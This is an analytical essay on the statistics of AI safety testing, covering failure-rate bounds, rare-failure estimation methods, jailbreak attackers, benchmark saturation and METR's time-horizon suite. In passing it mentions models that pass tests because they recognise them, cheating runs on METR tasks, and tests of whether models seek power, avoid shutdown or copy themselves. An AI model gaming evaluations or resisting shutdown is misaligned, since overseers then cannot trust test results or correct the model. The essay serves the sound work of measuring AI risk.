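The rule of three assumes that each trial is an independent, random draw from real use. Tests of AI models often break this assumption. METR, for example, runs each of its 228 tasks six times. If a test with this design produced no harmful outcome and every run were independent, the failure rate would be below about 1 in 456. If all six runs of a task always turned out the same way, there would be only 228 independent trials, and the bound would be 1 in 76. Repeating a prompt shows how much the model's behavior varies on that prompt, but not how it behaves on prompts that nobody tried.

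Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, worked out what happens when an assessor merely suspects that runs are correlated. In their model, one failure makes another more likely, as can happen when an error corrupts the software's memory or a car drives into bad weather. At the extreme, the first run's result determines all the others, so a million runs without a failure provide no more evidence than one.

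If an assessor allows for this possibility and always takes the most pessimistic view consistent with their beliefs, their confidence in the system rises with the first clean runs and later falls. This is because a very long clean record starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the checker is missing failures. A few isolated failures can then be better news than none, because they show that the test is able to find some. If the assessor thinks the system may be entirely free of faults, confidence levels off instead of falling. With 70% prior confidence in a faultless system and, say, 10% in correlated runs, it never gets above 87.5%, however long the test.

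These results concern conventional software and cars, but the same suspicion is reasonable for language models, and evaluation awareness strengthens it. If a model passes every trial because it recognises the test, none of those trials is evidence of how it will behave in real use.

More trials cannot make up for a test that leaves out some kinds of real use. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the test omits, such as requests in a language the testers do not speak. The model might fail on all of them, so without further evidence, even a billion trials with no failures cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. For a bound of 1 in 10,000, the test has to cover at least 99.99% of real use. This coverage is especially hard to achieve for newly released models, because people find uses for them that no earlier model had, and testers cannot sample requests that nobody has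 made yet.

The rule of three assumes that test inputs are sampled the same way as real requests, which isn't true when attackers choose their inputs. A jailbreak that always works might turn up in only one random request in a trillion, so the chance that 30,000 random trials include it is about 3 in 100 million. Once someone publishes it, the failure rate depends on how many people use it. If it accounts for one request in 1,000, the model fails at least that often, which is ten times the bound of 1 in 10,000 that the test appeared to establish. For misuse, the rule of three covers only accidental failures and careless attackers, and testers have to estimate the rest by searching for attacks.

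### Evidence from before the test

The main reply to all this is that nobody starts from ignorance. Developers know how they built a system, how its predecessors performed and what other checks it has passed, and that knowledge should count towards the claim. (There are also ways to estimate rare failures from fewer trials, by choosing the trials more cleverly.)

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, put this reply into numbers. Their assessor has some confidence θ, before any road testing, that the car's fatality rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The assessor wants confidence *c* that the rate is below a less demanding bound *p*. Zhao and colleagues make no other assumption about the assessor's beliefs, and take the worst case consistent with them, in which a car that misses its goal is only just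 worse than *p* and so very hard to tell from a good one. With no deaths in testing, the number of miles is approximately

n ≈ ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε)

Suppose the target is 95% confidence that a vehicle's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate, *p*, and the vehicle was designed to be 100 times safer than that. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the vehicle meets the design goal needs 69 million miles without a fatality, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. One who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million, and one who starts out 95% confident needs none.

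Prior evidence can therefore replace trials, but it has less effect on how fast the required number grows. For the assessor who starts out 90% confident, the formula gives about 0.75/(p − ε) trials, compared with 3/p under the rule of three. If the bound and the goal both become ten times stricter, the test still has to be ten times longer. It would stay the same length only if the developer had better prior evidence each time. No amount of testing justifies a bound below ε, because the assessor began with no grounds for expecting a lower failure rate.

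A single death would also greatly weaken the argument. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), an extended version, calculates the effect. For a bound of about 4 deaths per billion miles, an assessor who starts 90% confident needs about 186 million miles if nobody dies and 3.9 billion if one person does. That is roughly a 20-fold increase, whereas one death raises the rule of three's multiplier by only 58%. A car as safe as the assessor had hoped would hardly ever kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence against the belief on which the argument depends.

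Software updates also weaken the evidence. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million miles it needed, and the developer replaces it with version B. If the assessor is 99% confident that B is no worse, B needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, B needs about 170 million, more than A did. AI developers replace models every few months and often cannot be 99% sure that the new one is no worse in every respect that matters.

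It is hard to get 90% confidence from a development method's track record. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a method succeed *m* times out of *m*. The observer should give it a probability of (m + 1)/(m + 2) of succeeding next time, and so needs to see eight successes to reach 90% and 18 to reach 95%. Each success has to be a system that met the strict requirement, which people can know only after very long use. The new system also has to resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software.

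Mathematical proof has a different weakness, which is that it applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. For a neural network, there may be no adequate description of the behaviour to be proved. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful reply, for example. Zhao and colleagues place more hope in simple safety mechanisms that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a stop, because engineers can verify those by conventional methods. A developer could also verify some of the software around a model this way, such as a rule that stops an agent from making payments without a person's approval.

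British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, took a similar approach. Assessors could not assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence, so a plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate protections. In the formula for the tolerable failure rate, such protections reduce *S*, the harm from one software failure, and the number of trials needed falls in proportion.

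But protections can fail together. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent failures would explain. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everybody. Similarly, a request worded to get past one filter may well get past another. Two filters that each miss 1 harmful request in 10,000 will together miss 1 in 100 million only if their misses are independent. To establish that independence by testing, a developer needs about as many trials as testing the pair directly would take.

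## Estimating rare failures from fewer trials

The rule of three, which requires about 3/*p* clean trials, considers only whether the model failed each trial. Language models provide more information because they write by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then drawing one. Testers who can read those probabilities, or who sample many replies to the same query, can find out how close the model came to failing on a query it passed. Several research groups have used this information to estimate the rates of rare failures from fewer trials.

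### What one reply per query misses

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models trained to refuse them. They first generated one reply per request by choosing the most probable token at each step, then sampled 10,000 replies per request at random. An automatic judge decided which replies were harmful. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

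| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes may explain some of the increase. A judge that flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. But if the judge is equally reliable on all five models, false alarms can account for at most the 17.9% seen with Olmo-3-7B, which leaves most of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B unexplained.

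*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) used fewer replies per prompt, taking 100 from one model, and found that 5.5% were failures at the least random setting and 7.6% at the most random. A companion paper, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), cautions that replies to the same prompt may be correlated.

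Whether a model fails in real use depends on which query it happens to receive and which reply it happens to sample. Each query has its own probability of failure, often tiny but above zero, and a few queries can account for much of the total risk.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small set of queries to forecast the worst query in a much larger set. Their method has five steps.

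1. Testers draw queries at random from the kind they expect in use. For each query *x*, they measure *p_x*, the probability that one reply shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. They convert each probability to a score, s = −ln(−ln p_x). The score rises with the probability, and it spreads out the very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare.
3. They rank the scores. Among 1,000 queries, the highest score estimates the level that 1 query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest estimates the level that 1 in 100 reaches.
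4. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, ln(1/n) = a·s + b, where 1/*n* is the share of queries that score at least *s*.
5. They extend the line to a larger *n*, which gives s = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert the score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−s)).

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many different distributions, the largest value in a sample approximately follows one of three standard distributions as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assumed that these scores follow the Gumbel distribution, one of the three, whose tail is a straight line on this scale.

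To see how the forecast works, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-worst query has a failure probability of 1 in a million and the worst has 1 in 10,000. For simplicity, we can draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to all ten of the worst queries.

| Queries | Score of the worst query | Its failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
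| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.41 to the score. If the worst query in the test had an estimated failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the forecast is therefore that the worst of 100,000 queries will fail about once in 60 attempts. The forecast is sensitive to the few queries it is based on. If the worst query in the test had an estimated failure probability of 1 in 100,000 instead, the forecast would be 1 in 3,000, or 50 times lower.

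Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, on two Claude models and the base versions of both. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

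The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. Most forecasts were off by less than tenfold, so the others must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. Using more test queries reduced the typical error from about 100-fold with 100 queries to about 20-fold with 1,000.

The same data can also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply when each of *n* queries gets a single reply:

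1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each query is very unlikely to fail. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Jones and colleagues used a test of 1,000 queries to forecast this chance for up to 500,000 queries, and their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20.

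Extrapolation weakens the link between use and evaluation effort. If a more capable model gets ten times as many queries, testers can extrapolate ten times further without running more trials, but the forecast becomes less certain. Jones and colleagues leave calculating the uncertainty to later work, so their method gives a best guess, while a safety claim needs an upper bound that is rarely too low. A developer could multiply every forecast by ten as a margin, but that may not be enough, because some forecasts were off by more than a factor of a thousand.

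The saving also depends on how testers measure *p_x*. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could read from the model's token probabilities in a single pass. Real harmful answers can take many different forms, so in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku they sampled 100 replies per query, or 500 where failures were scarce. The forecasts were good, typically off by a factor of about 1.5. But at 100 replies per query, a test of 1,000 queries takes 100,000 replies, and the largest set they forecast in this experiment had only 10,000 queries. With this kind of sampling, the method saves trials only if testers forecast for much larger sets than that.

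### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling is an older technique that reduces the number of replies needed for each query. Angell and colleagues made an altered version of each model that gives harmful replies more often, sampled from that version, and corrected for the alteration afterwards. The estimate from *k* replies is

(1/k) × Σ w_i h_i

Here h_i is 1 if reply *i* is harmful and 0 otherwise. The weight w_i is the probability that the original model would write that exact reply, divided by the probability that the altered model would. The estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can.

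Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply to a query once in 10,000 tries, and the altered model does so once in 10. About 50 of 500 replies from the altered model would be harmful. If the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of those 50, each gets a weight of 0.001, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If testers sampled 500 replies from the original model instead, they would see no harmful replies 95% of the time.

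In this ideal case, where all harmful replies have the same weight, ordinary sampling would need about 550,000 replies to be as precise, roughly 1,000 times as many. Angell and colleagues measured a saving of 10 to 20 times. Real weights vary widely, and a few heavily weighted replies can dominate the estimate. The method also worked on ordinary questions, where it estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or made things up.

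A 20-fold reduction would cut a test of 30,000 trials to 1,500. If the reduction stayed at 20-fold, a claim ten times stricter would still need ten times as many trials. In theory the reduction should increase as failures become rarer, which would slow the growth in effort, but the evidence does not cover very rare failures. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary replies per request and left out requests where those replies contained no failure. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which they could not check directly.

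Testers also need the model's weights to make the altered version. Outside testers of a closed model usually do not have them, so an independent check may take many more trials than the developer's own.

The estimate also depends on which failures the altered model produces. If it almost never produces the kinds that make up half of the original's failures, the estimate will usually be half the true rate. It will still look precise, because the remaining failures are consistent with one another.

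*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in November. The researchers sampled a billion replies from a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and labelled which ones contained harmless stand-ins for bad behaviour, such as swearing or using a Chinese character. This gave them the true failures for 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They then measured how closely the failures each method produced resembled the true ones.

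No method gave accurate estimates from few model runs. Methods that only gave the model new instructions or adjusted its internal state, as Angell and colleagues did, stopped improving after about 100,000 runs. One altered model produced its swear words inside strings of nonsense that the original would hardly ever write. Training the model on its own real failures eventually worked better, but it took about a million runs to match the other methods because testers first had to find those failures by ordinary sampling. By the rule of three, a direct test that finds no failures in only 300,000 runs can bound the rate at 1 in 100,000.

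Xun and colleagues also found that methods whose failures looked more realistic estimated the failure rate more accurately. Blending the altered model with the original, as Angell and colleagues did, made the failures more realistic for every method Xun and colleagues tried it on. This may partly explain why Angell and colleagues reported good results while those on the benchmark were poor.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

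Testers can also split a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 1 sample in 10 crosses the first threshold, 1 in 10 of those crosses the second, and so on up to a fifth threshold that counts as failure, the probability of failure is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. Testers estimate the probability of each step separately by generating new samples that start beyond the previous threshold.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares how many trials the two methods need. To estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10%, ordinary sampling takes around 10 million trials. The staged method takes about 20,000 per step, or 100,000 in all. If the failure is ten times rarer, ordinary sampling needs ten times as many trials, but the staged method needs only another 20,000. With the staged method, evaluation effort would therefore hardly grow as claims became stricter.

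Testers need a score for how close a harmless reply is to a harmful one. Engineers can measure how close a bridge is to its breaking load, but there is no obvious equivalent for a jailbreak. Wang and colleagues derived a score from the internal state of a second model that judges replies. On an image-recognition task, where they could check estimates against a million trials per image, their method's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a conventional staged method.

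Wang and colleagues' results on jailbreaks are less convincing. They report an error of 2.6%, but the reference values they compared against were uncertain by about 28%. The jailbreaks were also not rare, since the automated attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. The researchers made them rare by assuming that only a small share of users attack, such as 1 in 1,000, and multiplying the attack's success rate by that share. The experiment therefore does not show that the method can find a jailbreak that works once in a million attempts.

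Researchers have tested estimates of much lower rates on models small enough to find the true rate by brute force. Wu and Hilton (2025) set up this kind of test, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes and extends it. The task is to estimate how often a random input makes a model with one, two or four layers choose a particular next token, at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton found the true rates by running the models on more than four billion inputs of each of eight types.

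Parulekar and Liu compared three of Wu and Hilton's methods with a staged method of their own. Two of the older methods, which search for inputs that trigger a given token, often found none for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero, which would look like the best possible result in a safety test. The third method recombines parts of the model's internal states to create artificial examples, and tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The staged method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

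Which method is best depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. One standard penalty, for a true rate *t* and an estimate *e*, is

t/e − ln(t/e) − 1

This is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really expect. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, which makes averages useless. Parulekar and Liu therefore modified the rule to keep the penalty finite and let the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates.

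When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the staged method did best on two of the three models and tied on the other. When underestimates were penalized much more, the method that tends to overestimate did better. The second comparison is more relevant to a safety claim, because an overestimate leads to unnecessary caution, while an underestimate can lead to the release of a dangerous model.

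Nobody can repeat this check on a large model at such low rates, because it would take the billions of trials that these methods are supposed to avoid. Developers can validate a method at failure rates high enough to measure by direct sampling, but at lower rates they have to assume that it still works.

### Proof of danger and proof of safety

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption by computing a proven lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply to a prompt. Every possible reply is a path through a tree that branches at each token, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the path. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful paths and add up their probabilities. The total can never exceed the true probability of a harmful reply, however little of the tree they explore.

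In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was given a single dangerous question, and a reply counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. A search with a budget of 1,000 tokens proved that the model gives a harmful reply at least 4 times in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful replies and gave an upper bound of 5.2% on the rate. The true rate could be anywhere between these two bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

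If a developer claimed that the model fails on this question less than once in 10 million replies, the lower bound would refute the claim. A lower bound could not support such a claim, because a low total can mean either that the model is safe or that the search missed most of the harmful paths. To get an upper bound from the same tree, testers would have to add up the harmless paths. For an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, those paths would have to cover at least 99.99% of the probability, which is impractical for all but short replies because there are too many possible replies.

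SCARCE has a mathematical guarantee with the same limitation. Under its assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the estimate is no more than 20 times the true probability. If the estimate is 1 in 10,000, the true probability is probably at least 1 in 200,000, but the guarantee sets no upper limit on it. So far, the methods that need fewer trials and have a guarantee help testers who want to show that a model is dangerous much more than they help developers who want to show that it is safe.

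### Attackers, agents and changed use

These methods work best when an attacker uses the simplest strategy, which is to send the same request repeatedly. If the model fails on a request 1 time in 10,000, the attacker needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of success. Developers can use this estimate to decide how many repeated requests to allow.

Attackers can also rephrase the request. Angell and colleagues had another AI model write 25 versions of each request without trying to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated failure probability of Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% in the worst version. Estimates from 30% of the rewrites gave a good forecast of the worst cases among the other 70%, but all of them were random rewrites from the same source.

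An adaptive attacker learns from each refusal and moves towards requests unlike any in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study such attackers. When Wang and colleagues applied their method to a different style of attack, the error rose to about 42% and fell to 3% only after they recalibrated with labelled examples of the new style. Testers have no such examples until someone invents the attack, so they still have to search for attacks themselves.

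Long agent tasks cause a different problem for importance sampling. The weight of a reply is a product over all its tokens, so small differences between the original and altered models multiply. If the original is 1% more likely than the altered model to write each token, the weight is 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. Xun and colleagues saw signs of this in replies of up to 2,048 tokens, where every method did worse than on the main benchmark, even though the behaviours were not especially rare. An agent may write hundreds of thousands of tokens in one task. Angell and colleagues give formulas for extending their method to long reasoning and conversations, but they tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

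Extrapolation is also more expensive for agents. At an illustrative price of $10 a task, running 1,000 tasks 100 times each costs $1 million, more than three times the cost of a direct test that bounds the failure rate at 1 in 10,000.

Testers can avoid much of this effort if they can reduce a long task to one critical decision. Jones and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the instructions given to the model and forecast the worst case among up to 90,000 sets of instructions. The forecasts were typically off by about 15%, or by a factor of about 1.5 when no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not. They acknowledge that a model's choice between two options may not match its behavior in an open-ended task. The approach also works only for decisions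 that testers have thought of.

Like direct tests, all of these estimates assume that future queries resemble the test queries, so extrapolation does not help when people find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to live traffic. The developer could then keep measuring the worst current queries and forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. This handles gradual changes in use, but it can start only after release and must continue for as long as people use the model.

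## Tests that the strongest models outgrow

Estimates of failure rates matter for models that can cause harm. To argue that a model cannot cause harm, testers need tasks that it fails, and a more capable model fails fewer of them. This is the basis for the second premise of the argument for growth, that testers have to keep replacing their tests.

Suppose a model solves 98 of 100 hacking puzzles. The testers now know it can solve puzzles of that difficulty, but not how much harder a puzzle it could solve. A saturated test like this therefore provides no evidence that the model is unable to cause harm, even if the model is harmless.

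A saturated test can still show that a model is dangerous. If anyone who can solve the puzzles could do serious damage, a score of 98 is ample proof that the model could too, and testers can reuse the same puzzles on the next model. Old tests also remain useful for smaller models that still fail them. Testers need new tests mainly to show that one of the strongest models cannot do something.

### How often benchmarks saturate

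*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks and 14 properties that might be related to saturation. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling, and stagnated if the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling.

To measure this, they compare the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. For a benchmark of *n* questions the saturation index is

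S = exp(−(s₁ − s₅)² / V), where V = [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n

V is the squared standard error of the gap between the two scores. The index is 1 if the scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues used √*n* where an ordinary standard error would use *n*, so that the size of a benchmark would not dominate the result.

The index depends heavily on the choice of √n over *n*. If the best model scores 95% on 400 questions and the fifth best scores 91%, the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With *n*, it is 0.007, which counts as very low. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across their whole sample, the benchmarks kept roughly the same ranking, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band out of five.

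By the study's preferred index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so the 29 may include benchmarks that still show limits on what models can do. For example, if five models all scored 20%, a benchmark would look saturated, but the scores would still be good evidence that none of the models had mastered its tasks.

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend is not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a joint analysis. The other was the number of questions, though that result comes partly from the formula, in which more questions lower the index for the same scores.

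Keeping test data private had no detectable effect on saturation, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. Expert-built benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as ARC-AGI, still separated the top models after long exposure. If that pattern is real, longer-lasting tests will be more expensive to make, because experts' time costs more than hiding the answers.

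### Running out of hard tasks

METR's time-horizon suite shows what saturation does to a measurement that developers and testers use in safety decisions. Few of its 228 tasks take a person more than 16 hours, and none takes more than 30. The curve that METR (2026) fits to each model's results can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a skilled person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Models with very different values of *h* can get similar results on short tasks. The table compares two imaginary models, one with *h* = 30 hours and *β* = 0.8, the other with *h* = 100 hours and *β* = 0.5.

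| Task length | Success, 30-hour horizon | Success, 100-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 91% |
| 4 hours | 83% | 83% |
| 16 hours | 62% | 71% |
| 100 hours | 28% | 50% |

A tester with ten 16-hour tasks would measure a success rate with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, too large to tell 62% from 71%. For the difference to be twice the standard error, the tester would need about 110 tasks of 16 hours, or about 20 tasks of 100 hours. People would need 1,800 to 2,000 hours to complete either set once, so the longer tasks save no human time. But they let testers measure how the model does on 100-hour tasks instead of extrapolating the curve beyond its last data point. Extrapolation is risky because difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with task length, as Fithian found.

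METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeating the fit on random redraws of task families, tasks and attempts. When a model fails only a handful of tasks, some redraws contain hardly any of them, and the fitted horizon becomes much longer. This stretches the upper end of the interval much more than the lower end.

| Model | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
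| Claude Opus 4.5, 170 tasks | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 228 tasks | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without cheating runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 161 |

The figures for Opus 4.5 date from before METR corrected a fitting error in March 2026, and removing cheating runs left less data for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, the first two rows show that adding long tasks improved the test, and the other two show how quickly better models outgrew it.

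Running the existing tasks more often would not have helped much. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so repeating those tasks would have added almost no information. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an April 2026 critique, points out that Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes. Those 82 tasks, more than a third of the suite, therefore provided almost no information about the model's horizon. In a reply, a METR researcher accepted that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was "beyond the ability of METR to accurately measure" with these tasks.

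METR released the enlarged suite on 29 January. By 5 March, Cotra (2026) was calling it nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, as did METR in its winter progress report. On 8 May, 14 weeks after the suite's release, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of tests on 20 November, more than six months after that notice. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tests include far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR can again measure the strongest public models, but for half a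 year it had no reliable way to do so, while developers kept releasing models.

### What a replacement costs and how long it lasts

Most of the difficulty is in timing people on the tasks. METR described both building tasks and timing people on them as "super expensive", and says it did only as much of each as the original result needed. A reply to the April critique estimated that timing people for two of the suite's main components took several researcher-years, and the timings were still incomplete. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest.

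For a rough idea of the price, suppose a tester wants 30 long tasks, has three people complete each one, and pays them $100 an hour. Suppose also that the best model has a horizon of 40 hours and that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the recent rate Faisal cites.

| Length of the new tasks | Cost of human timings | Time until the horizon reaches that length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | $0.9 million | 5 months |
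| 200 hours | $1.8 million | 8 months |
| 400 hours | $3.6 million | 12 months |
| 800 hours | $7.2 million | 16 months |

Each doubling of task length doubles the cost of timing people on the tasks but keeps the suite useful for only 3.6 more months. The real cost would be higher, since people often fail long tasks and the tester has to pay for those attempts too.

Writing the tasks would add $300,000 if five people spent four months on it at $15,000 a month each. The tester also has to rerun older models, because a new suite changes their scores. When METR enlarged its suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Re-estimating 14 models, as METR did, would take about 19,000 runs at six per task, or $190,000 at an illustrative $10 a run. With 100-hour tasks, one full replacement would cost about $1.4 million in total and last about five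 months.

These prices are assumed, but the pattern does not depend on them. If testers keep the same number of tasks and the same standard of timing, the cost of each new suite rises in proportion to the horizon. This is the clearest case in which evaluation effort has to grow with capability, and the effort grows exponentially for as long as the horizon does.

Money cannot solve the whole problem, because long tasks also take people months to complete. A person working full time needs about 3.6 months to do 600 hours of work, and during any task longer than that, the horizon more than doubles. On the trend assumed above, the best models would have a 600-hour horizon in about 14 months. METR mostly writes tasks that it expects models to manage within one to two years, but models manage some of them much sooner. MirrorCode, a suite of long programming tasks that METR made with the research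 group Epoch AI, was partly saturated before it was finished. In one of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program, a job that Epoch AI thought would take an engineer weeks.

Testers can avoid much of the cost by estimating how long a task would take a person, as METR did for most of its long tasks, but the result is less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The confidence intervals widened by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a model with an estimated horizon of 20 hours could already be over a developer's 40-hour threshold.

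The rate of progress was much more robust, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Estimated times may therefore be good enough to forecast when models will reach a threshold, but not to show that a particular model is below it.

METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, so its limits apply to them too. Besides using longer human timings, testers can make tests of hacking ability harder by asking the model to find a real flaw in real software. They need unpublished flaws because the model may have read about published ones in training. At the prices that one testing company gave Axios, twenty unpublished flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the work of writing the tasks.

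Such a test also stops being useful when somebody else publishes the flaws, even if no model has passed it. Testers who report the flaws themselves have to buy new ones, but keeping the flaws secret to preserve the test leaves the software's users exposed.

If a developer already assumes that a model is good at hacking, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.6 Sol, it needs these expensive tests only to show that the model hasn't reached some higher level of ability.

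### Different tests instead of longer ones

Some people at METR doubt that extending the suite is the right response. According to a reply to the April critique, building and timing tasks will probably get exponentially harder while the results become less meaningful, because few jobs that take a person more than 16 hours are self-contained. A month of real work usually involves other people and changing instructions. On this view, METR should eventually stop measuring time horizons in their original form and measure something closer to the harm, such as how much a model speeds up AI research.

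METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

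Each participant in this design spends eight hours however able the models become, so evaluation effort could stay roughly flat. Nobody has to work without AI, which avoids a problem with an earlier kind of trial. METR used to compare developers working with and without AI, but some refused to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the measured speed-up was probably too low.

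But this kind of trial compares two models and does not measure how dangerous either is. A 1.8-fold speed-up may be reassuring if the developer already has good evidence that Opus 4.6 is far below a threshold. If that evidence is poor, conclusions based on the comparison are weak too, and repeating such comparisons over several generations adds more uncertainty at each step. The pilot also covered only one task, which will stop distinguishing between models once they have found nearly all the possible improvements.

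Another approach is to make tasks harder without making them longer. In METR's new tests, models design AI evaluations and score philosophical arguments. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments worse than people did. These results give an upper bound on the abilities of today's models, which another batch of well-defined programming tasks might not.

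The saving is smaller than it looks because experts have to read what the models produce, so this kind of test moves effort from building tasks to running them. A program can score most of METR's original tasks. But if a METR researcher took an hour to assess each of 200 proposed evaluations, assessing a single model would take five weeks, and each new model would take another five.

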